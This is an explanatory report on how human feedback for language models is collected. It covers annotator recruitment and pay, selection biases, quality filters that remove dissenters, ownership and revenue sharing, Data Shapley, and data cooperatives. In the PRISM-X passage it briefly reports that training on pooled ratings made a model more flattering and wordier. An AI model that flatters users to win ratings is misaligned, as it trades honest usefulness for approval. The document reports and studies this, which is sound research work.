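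Bold text mattered much less in votes cast after several turns of conversation, while varied vocabulary mattered about as much as before. People who spend longer with two models may rely less on eye-catching formatting, or those who choose to continue may be more careful readers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that people can also vote strategically to push a model up the ranking, despite the site's bot checks and vote limits.

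### Better models in return for feedback

Companies could offer users something more useful than a place on a leaderboard in return for feedback. In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) point out that leading AI laboratories collect most feedback on conversations with language models and keep it private. They propose an open pool of feedback, supported by feedback loops between users and specialised models. For example, a group of Welsh-speaking nurses might correct a model's medical Welsh. Developers would use the corrections to improve the model for the nurses, giving them a reason to keep correcting it. The corrections would also go into the pool for anyone to use.

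A specialised model could reduce the incentive problem because fewer people share the benefit of each correction. In the earlier example, a minute of care cost the user 25 cents and produced $500 of benefit spread over 500 million people. If 2,000 nurses shared the same benefit, each would get 25 cents, which equals the cost of the minute. The total benefit would probably be smaller with so few users, but each correction makes more difference to a model that has received few corrections.

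Openness weakens this incentive, because a nurse who never corrects anything can use the improved model too. Developers could reserve it for contributors, but then some people would submit careless corrections to get access. WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, shows that people will trade data for a service. Contributors got free use of GPT models by agreeing to share their conversations, but they got the same access whether their feedback was careful, careless or absent.

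Nobody seems to have tested whether the promise of a better specialised model makes people give more feedback, or more careful feedback. An experiment could randomly assign users to a model that improves with their corrections or one that stays the same, and compare how much they contribute over several months. It would also need to check the corrections against later outcomes, because users might train their model to agree with them and be satisfied with it even when it is wrong.

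## Whose judgments end up in the data?

A developer who wants feedback from a broad range of people can lose that breadth at four points. Only some people hear about the work, only some of those accept the pay, and only some applicants pass the screening test. Those who pass do very different amounts of work.

### How a pay rate can reverse the majority

Suppose 70% of a model's users have salaried jobs and prefer the shorter of two answers, while the other 30% are students and prefer the longer one. The developer advertises for annotators at $15 an hour on a site with 1,000 members, of whom 600 have salaried jobs and 400 are students. Four in ten of the students accept, but only one in ten of the salaried members do, since most of them already earn more. Three quarters of the student applicants pass the screening test, compared with half of the salaried applicants, perhaps because the staff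 who mark it also like long answers. Each student annotator then has time for 100 comparisons, and each salaried annotator has time for 50.

| Stage | Salaried | Students | Students' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 users of the model | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Members of the site | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Accept $15 an hour | 60 | 160 | 73% |
| Pass the test | 30 | 120 | 80% |
| Comparisons completed | 1,500 | 12,000 | 89% |

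The long answer would lose a vote among users by 70 to 30, but it wins 89% of the recorded comparisons. The pay rate reverses the majority. If $40 an hour attracted 45% of the salaried members and 60% of the students, 53% of applicants would prefer the short answer. But higher pay might not help if it attracted more applicants than the developer needed and the places went to whoever replied fastest.

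A developer who knows each annotator's occupation could correct the imbalance by giving each salaried annotator's judgment nearly 19 times the weight of a student's. The model would then depend heavily on 30 people who accepted a pay rate that nine in ten of their peers turned down. If those 30 also like longer answers than their peers do, weighting by occupation won't remove that bias from the data.

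### Who supplied the early datasets

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to supply feedback for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a screening test that measured, among other things, how often applicants ranked answers as the researchers did. The contractors who passed agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Contractors in a separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed with each other on about 77%. Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore didn't make the group unusually unanimous, although it may have changed what its members agreed on. The unscreened group liked InstructGPT's answers about as much as the screened group did, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people who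 trained it.

Roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers had supplied about 80% of Anthropic's early preference data after about two weeks, according to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The published dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. If the early pattern had lasted, each of the 20 would have judged about 6,800 comparisons and each of the other 95 about 360. Developers have good reason to rely on experienced annotators, who need less supervision, but doing so gives those annotators' habits a large influence on the reward model. Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing but didn't select them for agreement, and its researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons.

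OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chatbot, had far more contributors and paid none of them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 volunteers, but 89% of annotators identified as male and their median age was 26. The project accepted 35 languages, yet most of the data is in English and Spanish. Not paying contributors removed one source of selection, but the dataset still depended on people with the free time and enthusiasm to help build a chatbot.

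Readers of other research often can't tell who the annotators were. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers reported how they recruited annotators for 90% of the tasks, but reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24% and training for 19%. They often left out pay and demographics too, especially when the annotators were evaluating a model.

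### Datasets built for breadth

PRISM, the source of the earlier question about South Africa's president, was an attempt to collect judgments from a more representative group of people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. They matched samples of 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies, because otherwise Prolific's many European and North American members would have taken most of the places. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

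Everyone earned £9 an hour. That was below the British minimum wage for most adult employees, but about ten times what the Egyptian data workers described earlier made on platforms. The same rate may therefore have attracted different people in different countries.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset followed in 2025. Zhang and colleagues hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, which set pay by country and education. Every annotator went through training and attention checks. The researchers balanced age, gender and ethnicity within each country for a subset of 2,215 people.

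| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |
| Total comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons by the median annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

Neither project randomly varied the pay, so we can't tell how a different rate would have changed who took part or what they preferred.

A newer dataset, *PLURAL* (2026), uses survey answers instead of recruiting annotators, so it doesn't select people by their willingness to do annotation work. It converts answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples, into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons for 20 countries. This method assumes that a person's answers to a survey about values predict which chatbot reply they would choose. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on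 the data represented their national values better.

### How much do preferences differ?

Quotas for each country would miss much of the disagreement. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in samples representative of the same five countries. Each participant chose between four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Some answers reflected traditional or secular values, and others emphasised security or self-expression. For example, a reply to someone grieving might offer religious comfort or say that healing takes time. Within every country, people's choices varied widely in both respects.

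The 21 language models the researchers tested were much more alike. In English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. This limits what even a perfectly representative group of annotators can teach a model, because they can't choose an answer they never see. When a model generated four answers independently, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers representing diverse values raised that to 60%, and Community Alignment uses this method.

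PRISM's participants in different regions rated models differently. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than in the overall ranking, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

They also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. The US sample as a whole gave slightly higher ratings to models chosen by 100 White Americans than to models chosen by a representative group of 100, but non-White participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average rating would have preferred the all-White group. No choice could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model had at most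 a 45% chance of giving the answer a participant liked best out of the four on the screen.

Demographic categories explain only a small part of individual disagreement, at least about harm, so a sample can match the census and still contain an unusual mix of opinions. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower ratings, while people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%.

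A follow-up to PRISM suggests that pooling feedback from varied people can work nearly as well as tailoring a model to each of them. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, paying £12 an hour, and 530 took part. In blind conversations, the participants preferred a model trained on everyone's PRISM feedback to the standard version. A model that also adapted to each person's past ratings did only marginally better.

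One explanation is that people mostly want similar things from a chatbot. Another is that a few dozen ratings are too few to learn much about a person, particularly when the answers they rated were so similar. The two thirds who didn't return may also have had less typical tastes. Training on ratings from this varied group still made the model more flattering and wordier, so varying the annotators doesn't prevent the problems with short-term ratings described earlier.

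### Filters that remove dissent

Buyers often discard annotators whose answers look unreliable, which can undo the work of recruiting a varied group. If each person's preference is firm on the pair of answers that splits people 73 to 27, someone in the majority agrees with about 73% of the others, and someone in the minority with about 27%. If the buyer then removes the 15% of people with the lowest agreement, they all come from the minority. The minority's share falls from 27% to 14%, and the fitted Bradley–Terry gap rises from 1 to 1.8, although nobody answered carelessly.

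Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters that score annotators by their answers. They needed data in which other checks had already identified the spammers, and found only two suitable datasets among 22 candidates. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for safety. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers.

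On the safety data, two of the filters identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed just the lowest-scoring few per cent. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. Once a filter removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average answer generally moved further from the genuine annotators' average. Most spammers answered much like everybody else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Filters that treat unusual or varied answers as a sign of spam can therefore remove honest dissenters and keep someone who always clicks "No".

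The 18.6% of harm verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues reported as reversed, mentioned earlier, involved a filter for inconsistent annotators. The people in Li and colleagues' data had rated each prompt only once, so the researchers couldn't measure consistency by repeating questions. Instead, they had three AI models sort the prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. They then calculated, for each annotator and theme,

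inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in seriousness, because the dataset deliberately runs from harmless to dangerous. Someone who rates every privacy question at 30 and every weapons question at 90 gets a perfect score of 0, while someone who distinguishes an innocent question about weapons from a threatening one looks inconsistent. The measure may therefore penalise people for reading carefully.

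Ghafouri and colleagues tested how filtering annotators changed the verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. A buyer would remove the less consistent annotators, which changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

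Even that figure may exaggerate the effect of filtering for consistency. The dataset contains many borderline prompts, so dropping a random half of the annotators might also have reversed some verdicts. The 13-point difference in strictness between the two halves is better established. Annotators' demographics hardly predicted their consistency, so a buyer could remove the less consistent half, keep much the same mix of ages and ethnicities, and still end up with a stricter group.

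Checks that don't depend on contested opinions are safer. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had people rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images and included five completely harmless ones as checks. The researchers also flagged suspicious behaviour, such as spending only a few seconds on each item, and reviewed those cases by hand. Someone with strict or permissive views on borderline images can pass all of these checks. But someone who rates every image as harmless also gets the five check images right, so checks should include some clearly harmful items too.

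Another approach is to look for groups of annotators who disagree systematically. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate answer for the majority and the minority on each item. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, and it did about as well for the minority as for the majority. But it performed poorly when few minority annotators had judged an item, so it can't make up for recruiting too few of them.

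### Appealing to the public benefit

A developer could also tell people how their contribution would help others, which might reach those who don't respond to pay. A field experiment on openHPI, a German platform for free online courses, tested this approach with requests for personal data. Between September 2019 and February 2020, the researchers showed pop-up messages to people who were still active in the second week of four computing courses, randomly assigning them to three groups of more than 2,000 each. One group got a simple request to complete their user profiles, which had 11 optional fields such as age, gender and job. Another also read that the information would help improve the platform for all its users. The third got that message plus an explanation of who would see the data and how the platform would protect it.

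Two weeks later, people who had read about the public benefit had filled in 5.3% more fields than those who got the simple request, and people who had also read about privacy had filled in 6.4% more. The difference between 5.3% and 6.4% could easily be chance. Both effects were small, at about one extra field for every five people. In the group that read about both, the average number of completed fields rose from 2.5 to 4.0, but the text accounted for only about 0.2 of that increase, and most of the rest probably came from the reminder itself.

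The appeals did not clearly increase the share of people who filled in at least one field. But for the four most sensitive fields, including employer and education, 12% more people gave at least one answer than in the group with the simple request. This suggests that an appeal can persuade some people to share information they would otherwise keep private.

The profile data also became more diverse. Among people who stated their gender, the share of women rose by 2.4 percentage points in the group that read about privacy, and more people in their twenties gave their age. However, these changes are relative to the same group before the message, and the mix changed in the same direction in all three groups, so the reminder may have caused much of the change. The researchers also couldn't see the characteristics of people who left their profiles blank, so they couldn't check whether the new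 mix better matched the platform's users as a whole.

Completing a profile takes a few minutes and requires no judgment. A similar appeal might persuade a wider range of people to try comparing a model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would do it carefully or keep going past the first few pairs.

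## Does owning a correction change what people supply?

An annotator who corrects a model's answer usually has no claim on the correction after submitting it. Some economists argue that she would take more care if she kept a stake in it. But "owning" a correction can mean having the right to more money whenever someone reuses it, to withdraw it, to take it to another buyer, or to decide what others may do with it. Each of these rights could affect her differently.

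### Who holds these rights?

Hardly anyone who supplies feedback has a right to further payment. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, an annotator's work belongs to the buyer as soon as she finishes it, even if she hasn't been paid, and she assigns any remaining rights for no extra money. A buyer who rejects the work for good cause can therefore apparently keep it for nothing. Annotators who work through a data company are in a similar position. Under Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), Anthropic owns everything its suppliers create for it, and the suppliers must obtain any rights their workers hold. Users don't get royalties either. X can train models on what its users post, and its terms treat access to the service as "sufficient compensation", according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

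The right to withdraw feedback is stronger in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to delete their personal data, and Mercor accepts such requests. An annotator's judgments probably count as personal data if the company stores them under her name. In a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's highest court treated the examiner's comments as information about the examiner as well as the candidate. But the right to deletion has exceptions, and deleting a record doesn't remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

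Users can sometimes keep their conversations out of training, but giving feedback may override that choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that in 2025 Anthropic began training on Claude users' conversations unless they opted out, whereas before they had to opt in. The opt-out doesn't cover material that a user gives feedback on, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*. A user who has opted out and then presses thumbs-down therefore lets Anthropic train on what she rated. Anthropic made the same exception in older terms that otherwise largely ruled out training on private material.

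Annotators usually can't sell the same correction twice. For example, annotators for Moonvalley, a Canadian AI company, lose access to their work when a project ends (*Annotator Master Services Agreement*, 2025). The GDPR gives people a right to a portable copy of some data they have provided, but a record of which answer an annotator preferred is worth little without the answers, which belong to someone else.

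An annotator might gain more from taking her track record with her. If new buyers could see how she had done on golden questions over several years, she would have a reason to stay careful. Mercor gives contractors a letter confirming that they worked on a project, with details such as dates and pay, but it doesn't show how well they did the work.

Buyers of feedback nearly always decide what happens to it, and annotators may not know who the buyer is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers, whose managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Businesses that buy AI services have more control. OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

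### The case for a lasting stake

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl are among the best-known advocates of paying people for their data. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Lanier, Weyl, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and others argued that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that belongs to whoever collects it. They proposed treating data as labour and paying the people who produce it, which would give those people a reason to supply more and better data.

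An hourly wage already treats data as labour. Ownership could add a payment that depends on how useful the work later proves. Suppose a lawyer could spend three more hours checking a grading rubric, and values that time at $150. If the buyer pays a flat $200 and would accept the unchecked rubric, checking it earns her nothing. Suppose the buyer instead pays one cent for every answer it grades with the rubric. She earns $300 if the rubric is sound and the buyer uses it on 30,000 answers, but only $50 if it is faulty and the buyer drops it after 5,000. If checking would fix the fault, it earns her an extra $250, which is more than the $150 her time is worth.

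This works for rubrics because a developer can count how often it uses each one, but it is harder to apply to corrections. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) reports that Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models for Mercor, found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week because the model had absorbed them. A payment per use would have stopped at that point, even if the improvement lasted for years. To benefit from the lasting improvement, she would have needed a share of what the model earned.

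A lasting stake also delays payment and makes it less certain. Most of the Egyptian data workers described earlier needed their earnings to pay bills, and people in that position may prefer $200 now to a chance of $300 later. A project that paid mainly in royalties would attract people who can afford to wait, so it might get more careful feedback from a less representative group.

### What data deals pay

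Companies that license data for AI rarely promise a share of the revenue to the people who created it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly known deals, nearly all for news, images, academic writing or user-generated content. Only six mention sharing revenue with contributors.

The parties disclosed no amount for 57 of the deals. The other 16 add up to $677.3 million, but that total is rough because it counts all five years of OpenAI's $250 million deal with News Corp and only one year of Google's $60 million-a-year deal with Reddit. Only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a published amount. In that deal, HarperCollins offered authors a fixed fee of $2,500 per book, which gives them no stake in what the model later earns.

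Jia and colleagues argue that people who sell their data outright lose any financial reason to maintain its quality or keep consent records up to date. This is plausible for a medical database that someone has to keep correcting. But they didn't compare the quality of data sold outright with that of data sold for a continuing share, and none of the deals they discuss appears to cover annotation.

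### Why a share of revenue gives little reason for care

A few organisations offer contributors a stake. For example, Karya pays royalties and Vana promotes user-owned models. But a share of a large project's revenue barely depends on any one person's work.

Suppose 10,000 annotators share 20% of a model's revenue equally, and one of them does an hour of careful work that adds $50 to revenue. The annotators' pool grows by $10, and her share of that is a tenth of a cent. If she values the hour at $15, her work would have to add $750,000 to revenue for her to earn that much.

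In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that a more generous percentage doesn't solve the problem. If s is one person's share of revenue, extra effort is worthwhile for her when

s × extra revenue from the effort ≥ cost of the effort to her

For the group, the effort is worthwhile when the extra revenue at least covers its cost. The two conditions match only if s is 1. But if s were 1 for all 10,000 people, the group would have to pay out $10,000 for every dollar it earned. So whenever a group divides exactly what it earns, and nobody can observe individual effort, some members have too little reason to work.

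Holmström's solution was to have an outsider keep the money if the group misses a target. If the target is $10 million and the model earns a dollar less, nobody gets anything, so any lapse could cost everyone their share. Five specialists who can check each other's work might accept such a contract, but 10,000 annotators have no control over the rest of the training, so their pay would depend largely on luck.

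Ordinary revenue sharing also gives each person a stronger incentive when the group is small, but the incentive is still weak. If five specialists shared the 20%, the person who worked the hour that added $50 would earn $2 from it. Annotators might still take more care because they consider a share fair and want to return the favour, but a higher wage might produce the same goodwill. Some of Ho and colleagues' proofreaders may have taken more care for this reason after getting an unconditional dollar.

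### Paying for measured contribution

Each annotator would have a better reason to be careful if her payment depended on how much her own work improved the model. Ghorbani and Zou proposed a way to measure this in *Data Shapley* (2019). It uses the Shapley value, a formula from 1953 for dividing a group's earnings. Imagine that contributors join a project one at a time, and that the developer retrains the model after each arrival. Person i's Shapley value is

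φ_i = average over all joining orders of [V(earlier arrivals and i) − V(earlier arrivals)]

where V is the value of a model trained on those people's data. For example, suppose two lawyers' corrections are worth $60 each on their own but only $80 together, because they overlap. Whoever joins first adds $60 and the other adds $20, so each has a Shapley value of $40. The values always add up to the total.

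If the developer could measure contributions perfectly and still paid out 20% of revenue, the annotator would earn about $10 for the hour that added $50. That is 10,000 times what she would earn for it under equal sharing, but still less than the $15 her time was worth to her.

Exact measurement is impossible for a large project. With 10,000 annotators, the developer would have to train a model on every possible subset of them, and the number of subsets has more than 3,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which annotators could join, and stop working through an order once more data makes little difference. The developer still has to retrain the model many times. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this retraining in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024). At each step of training, they estimate how much each example reduces the model's error on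 a separate test set, and add up these estimates.

Measured contributions can also be very noisy. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and Wang and Jia showed in *Data Banzhaf* (2023) that this randomness can change which examples appear most valuable. Suppose a model's test score typically varies by 0.2 points between runs, and one annotator's work raises it by 0.01 points. To estimate her contribution with a standard error half its size, a developer would need about 6,400 runs, half of them without her data. The single-run method avoids this repeated training, but it measures her data's effect in one run, and she might have earned more or less in another.

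For preference comparisons, this kind of pay could again tempt people to hide unpopular opinions. Take the pair that splits people 73 to 27, and suppose the test set splits the same way. A reward model that starts by scoring both answers equally has to learn a gap of 1 in A's favour. Until it reaches that gap, each vote for A reduces its error on the test set and each vote for B increases it. In the simplest version of the single-run method, honest votes for B would therefore get negative scores, and someone who preferred B could earn more by voting for A.

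People could also raise their pay by submitting duplicates. If one of the two lawyers resubmits her corrections from a second account, she earns $46.67 in total, and the other lawyer's payment falls to $33.33.

Jia and colleagues propose a marketplace that would test data on small models before a sale and could divide the proceeds by Shapley value. They have not built it. The unsolved problems they list include gaming and whether results from small tests would hold for other kinds of models and tasks.

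### Training a replacement

Ownership may matter more to professionals who think they are teaching a model to do their jobs. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors for work that will help make their jobs obsolete, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). These contractors could try to protect themselves by teaching the model less than they know.

Economists call a similar response to demanding managers the ratchet effect. If a worker finishes an eight-hour task in five hours, her manager may allow only five next time, so workers hold back if they expect this. The sociologist Donald Roy saw this while working in an American machine shop in the 1940s, where machinists limited their output because they expected management to cut the piece rate.

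The conditions for a ratchet exist in AI training. Nearly all the workers interviewed for the feature 凤凰网 published said projects came to demand more work in less time for lower pay. One retail expert's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. A rater of Google's AI answers had her time cut from 30 minutes to 15, according to Guardian reporting summarised by Human Resources Director.

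But some annotators responded by hiding how long they took. Chris, who used to write for television, turned off Mercor's monitoring software while he read instructions to look faster. If he ran over the time limit, he finished the task unpaid. He was afraid of losing his place on the project. His unpaid hours made the limit look realistic, which would give managers less reason to relax it.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that participants restricted their output when they expected firms to respond by demanding more. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This suggests that annotators who can see hundreds of others waiting for the same tasks might not hold back.

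Some workers do fear being replaced. One screenwriter said that an Emmy-winning director had compared the work to being handed a shovel to dig his own grave. Perez Sands decided that "my job is actually making this more of a monster" and left for a job in sales. These accounts show that people worry and that some quit, but not whether those who stay withhold knowledge. One contractor, mentioned earlier, did tell Cox that he sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage training.

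A person who fears that her corrections will reduce her profession's earnings may still have little reason to withhold them. Suppose a careful correction will cost the profession $1,000 in future earnings, spread evenly over 100,000 people. The person who supplies it loses one cent. If she withholds it, she risks her own pay mainly to protect her colleagues, and one of them may supply it anyway. She has more reason to withhold it if few others know what she knows, or if her own employer plans to replace her with the model.

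A field experiment in Pakistan shows how workers can obstruct a technology that threatens their income. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues gave football manufacturers a cutting tool that wasted less material, but few adopted it. The tool slowed cutters down at first, and most of them were paid by the piece. The researchers concluded that workers had misled owners about the tool's value. More firms adopted it after the researchers offered workers about a month's pay, with no share of the savings, for showing the owner that they could use it well.

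For professionals who might lose their careers, the payment would have to be far larger. If 10,000 of them each lost $60,000 a year, a 20% share of revenue would cover their losses only if the model brought in $3 billion a year. Each professional would get nearly the same amount however carefully she worked, so the share would mainly affect whether she agreed to take part.

### Does it matter who holds the data?

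People may also be more willing to contribute if they trust whoever controls the data. In *The Social Dilemma of Big Data*, Hillebrand and Hornuf (2021) asked 1,696 Americans on Mechanical Turk to imagine uploading personal data to a shared database. The database would run a digital assistant that helped people live more healthily or reduce their carbon emissions. Participants' average willingness to contribute was 54 on a scale from 1 to 100.

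The researchers then asked some participants to divide 100 points between three possible operators, according to how willing they would be to give each their data. A large technology company got 29.5 points on average, an Ivy League university 33.1 and a federal agency 33.8. (These averages add up to slightly less than 100.) The company's small disadvantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants thought the company was the most skilled of the three and the least trustworthy. Those who trusted it more were more willing to give it data, but its perceived skill made no clear difference.

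The size of the public benefit had no clear effect on people's willingness to contribute, whether the assistant would cut each user's emissions by 10% or by 50%, although a later check suggested that they hadn't registered the difference. They were somewhat more willing when the risk of a leak was lowest, averaging 58 compared with about 53 at higher risks. The instructions described that lowest risk as both 0.001% and 1 in 1,000, which is 0.1%, so it isn't clear which figure people had in mind.

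These answers are stated intentions, since nobody uploaded any data. Hillebrand and Hornuf expect that fewer people would actually donate, because people often say they will share information and then don't. Agreeing to hand over existing records is also different from spending an hour judging answers carefully. Participants could choose only between a company, a university and the government, so the experiment can't show whether they would have given more to a database they controlled themselves.

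## What does collective control change, and what have data cooperatives shown?

Hillebrand and Hornuf's participants could offer their data only to organisations they didn't control. In a data cooperative, the people who supply the data own the organisation and control it democratically. If annotators formed one, they could negotiate pay and deadlines together, check each other's work and decide which developers may use that work. Jonas Valente, who studies digital work platforms at the Oxford Internet Institute, told TIME that AI systems would be better if the workers behind them had more power. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from other kinds of data, such as voice recordings, or from groups of workers who shared their pay without owning anything.

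### Who owns, who votes and who is paid

*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes cooperatives from data trusts and data unions. A newer alternative is the token-based pool, whose contributors receive digital tokens representing their stake.

| | Who owns the data? | Who votes? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members keep the rights to their own data and jointly own the organisation | Members, usually with one vote each | Members, if the cooperative shares its income |
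| Data trust | Trustees hold it for other people | Trustees decide, within the terms of a deed | Whoever the deed names |
| Data union | Varies | Members give the union a mandate to bargain | Members, through the deals it negotiates |
| Token-based pool | Contributors, who may also own part of the resulting model | Token holders, often in proportion to their tokens | Contributors, often in proportion to what their data adds |

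Fink (2024) points out in *Data cooperative* that some organisations call themselves data cooperatives but lack a cooperative's legal form and management.

Annotators would also start from a weaker position than the members of most data cooperatives. Patients who pool their medical records can refuse to share them, but annotators usually sign away the rights to their work before they begin. They would first have to persuade a buyer to let them keep some of those rights, probably by refusing to work otherwise.

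### How collective control could improve feedback

Negotiating longer time limits may improve the quality of feedback more than negotiating higher pay. Many of the American data workers described earlier said they had too little time to work accurately. Suppose a buyer allows 10 minutes for a comparison that takes 15 to judge properly. If one annotator refuses the task, she loses the fee and someone else does it, but if most of the qualified annotators refuse, the buyer has to allow more time or miss its deadline. Refusing together would work better for a small group of specialists than for people doing tasks that hundreds of others are waiting to take.

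Members may also be good at spotting careless work, because they know the task and its shortcuts. If they share their income, they have a reason to look for careless work, since they all lose money when the buyer rejects a colleague's work. But when they review preference comparisons, they have the same trouble as the buyer in telling carelessness from an unusual opinion.

A cooperative might attract people who distrust technology companies. Hillebrand and Hornuf found that people were more willing to give data to a company they trusted, and some who distrust companies might trust an organisation they helped to run. Including them would make the feedback more representative if their tastes differ from everyone else's. However, someone who objects to AI companies may not join a cooperative that sells to those companies.

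Members could also refuse particular uses of their feedback, but if they do so individually, the remaining data can misrepresent the membership. Suppose 40% of members object to a project, and they prefer the more cautious of two answers 80% of the time, while the others prefer it 40% of the time. If everyone contributes, the cautious answer is preferred in 56% of comparisons. If the objectors all withdraw, that falls to 40%, and the data favor the less cautious answer. A binding vote avoids this because the developer gets either all the members' judgments or none. But data cooperatives often let members withdraw their own data at any time, and Fink thinks they should.

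### Free-riders, insiders and missing members

Collective bargaining has its own incentive problem. If the cooperative wins a longer time limit, annotators who never joined benefit as much as those who risked losing work for it. In a large cooperative, each member also gets only a tiny share of the revenue her extra care brings in, as with the shared royalties described earlier.

A few active members can end up controlling a cooperative. If 300 of its 10,000 members vote on an issue, 151 people can decide it. Many cooperatives reduce members' work by having them elect a board. Fink warns that cooperatives often turn into ordinary hierarchies if they don't teach members how to govern them. In a token-based pool, a few people with many tokens may be able to outvote everyone else. Active members of an annotators' cooperative could also write the instructions for judging answers, which would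 let them influence a model more openly than through the strategic voting described earlier.

Membership can be narrow even when anyone may join. Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays rural people for AI training data, first opened its app to everyone. Its chief executive, Manu Chopra, told TIME that the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Karya then asked local charities to hand out access codes, with requirements for income and diversity. There are no published figures on who joined after this change, but the account suggests that who recruits members can matter more than whether anyone may join.

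### EU rules in late 2026

Two EU laws could help annotators who want to organise, although neither gives them ownership of their feedback. The Data Governance Act regulates organisations, including data cooperatives, that connect people who have data with people who want to use it. Fink wrote in April 2024 that the act aims to increase trust in these organisations by limiting how they can resell data for profit and listing them in public registers. Governments offered the organisations little or no money. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed folding the act into another law, the Data Act.

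The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, creates a presumption of employment for platform workers. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees generally have stronger rights to bargain collectively than independent contractors, whose agreements on prices can violate competition law.

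The directive also gives workers the right to information about the automated systems that manage them and to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Those rights could help an annotator whose account a platform has closed without explanation. But they cover only work done in the EU, so they won't help the data workers in Egypt or Kenya.

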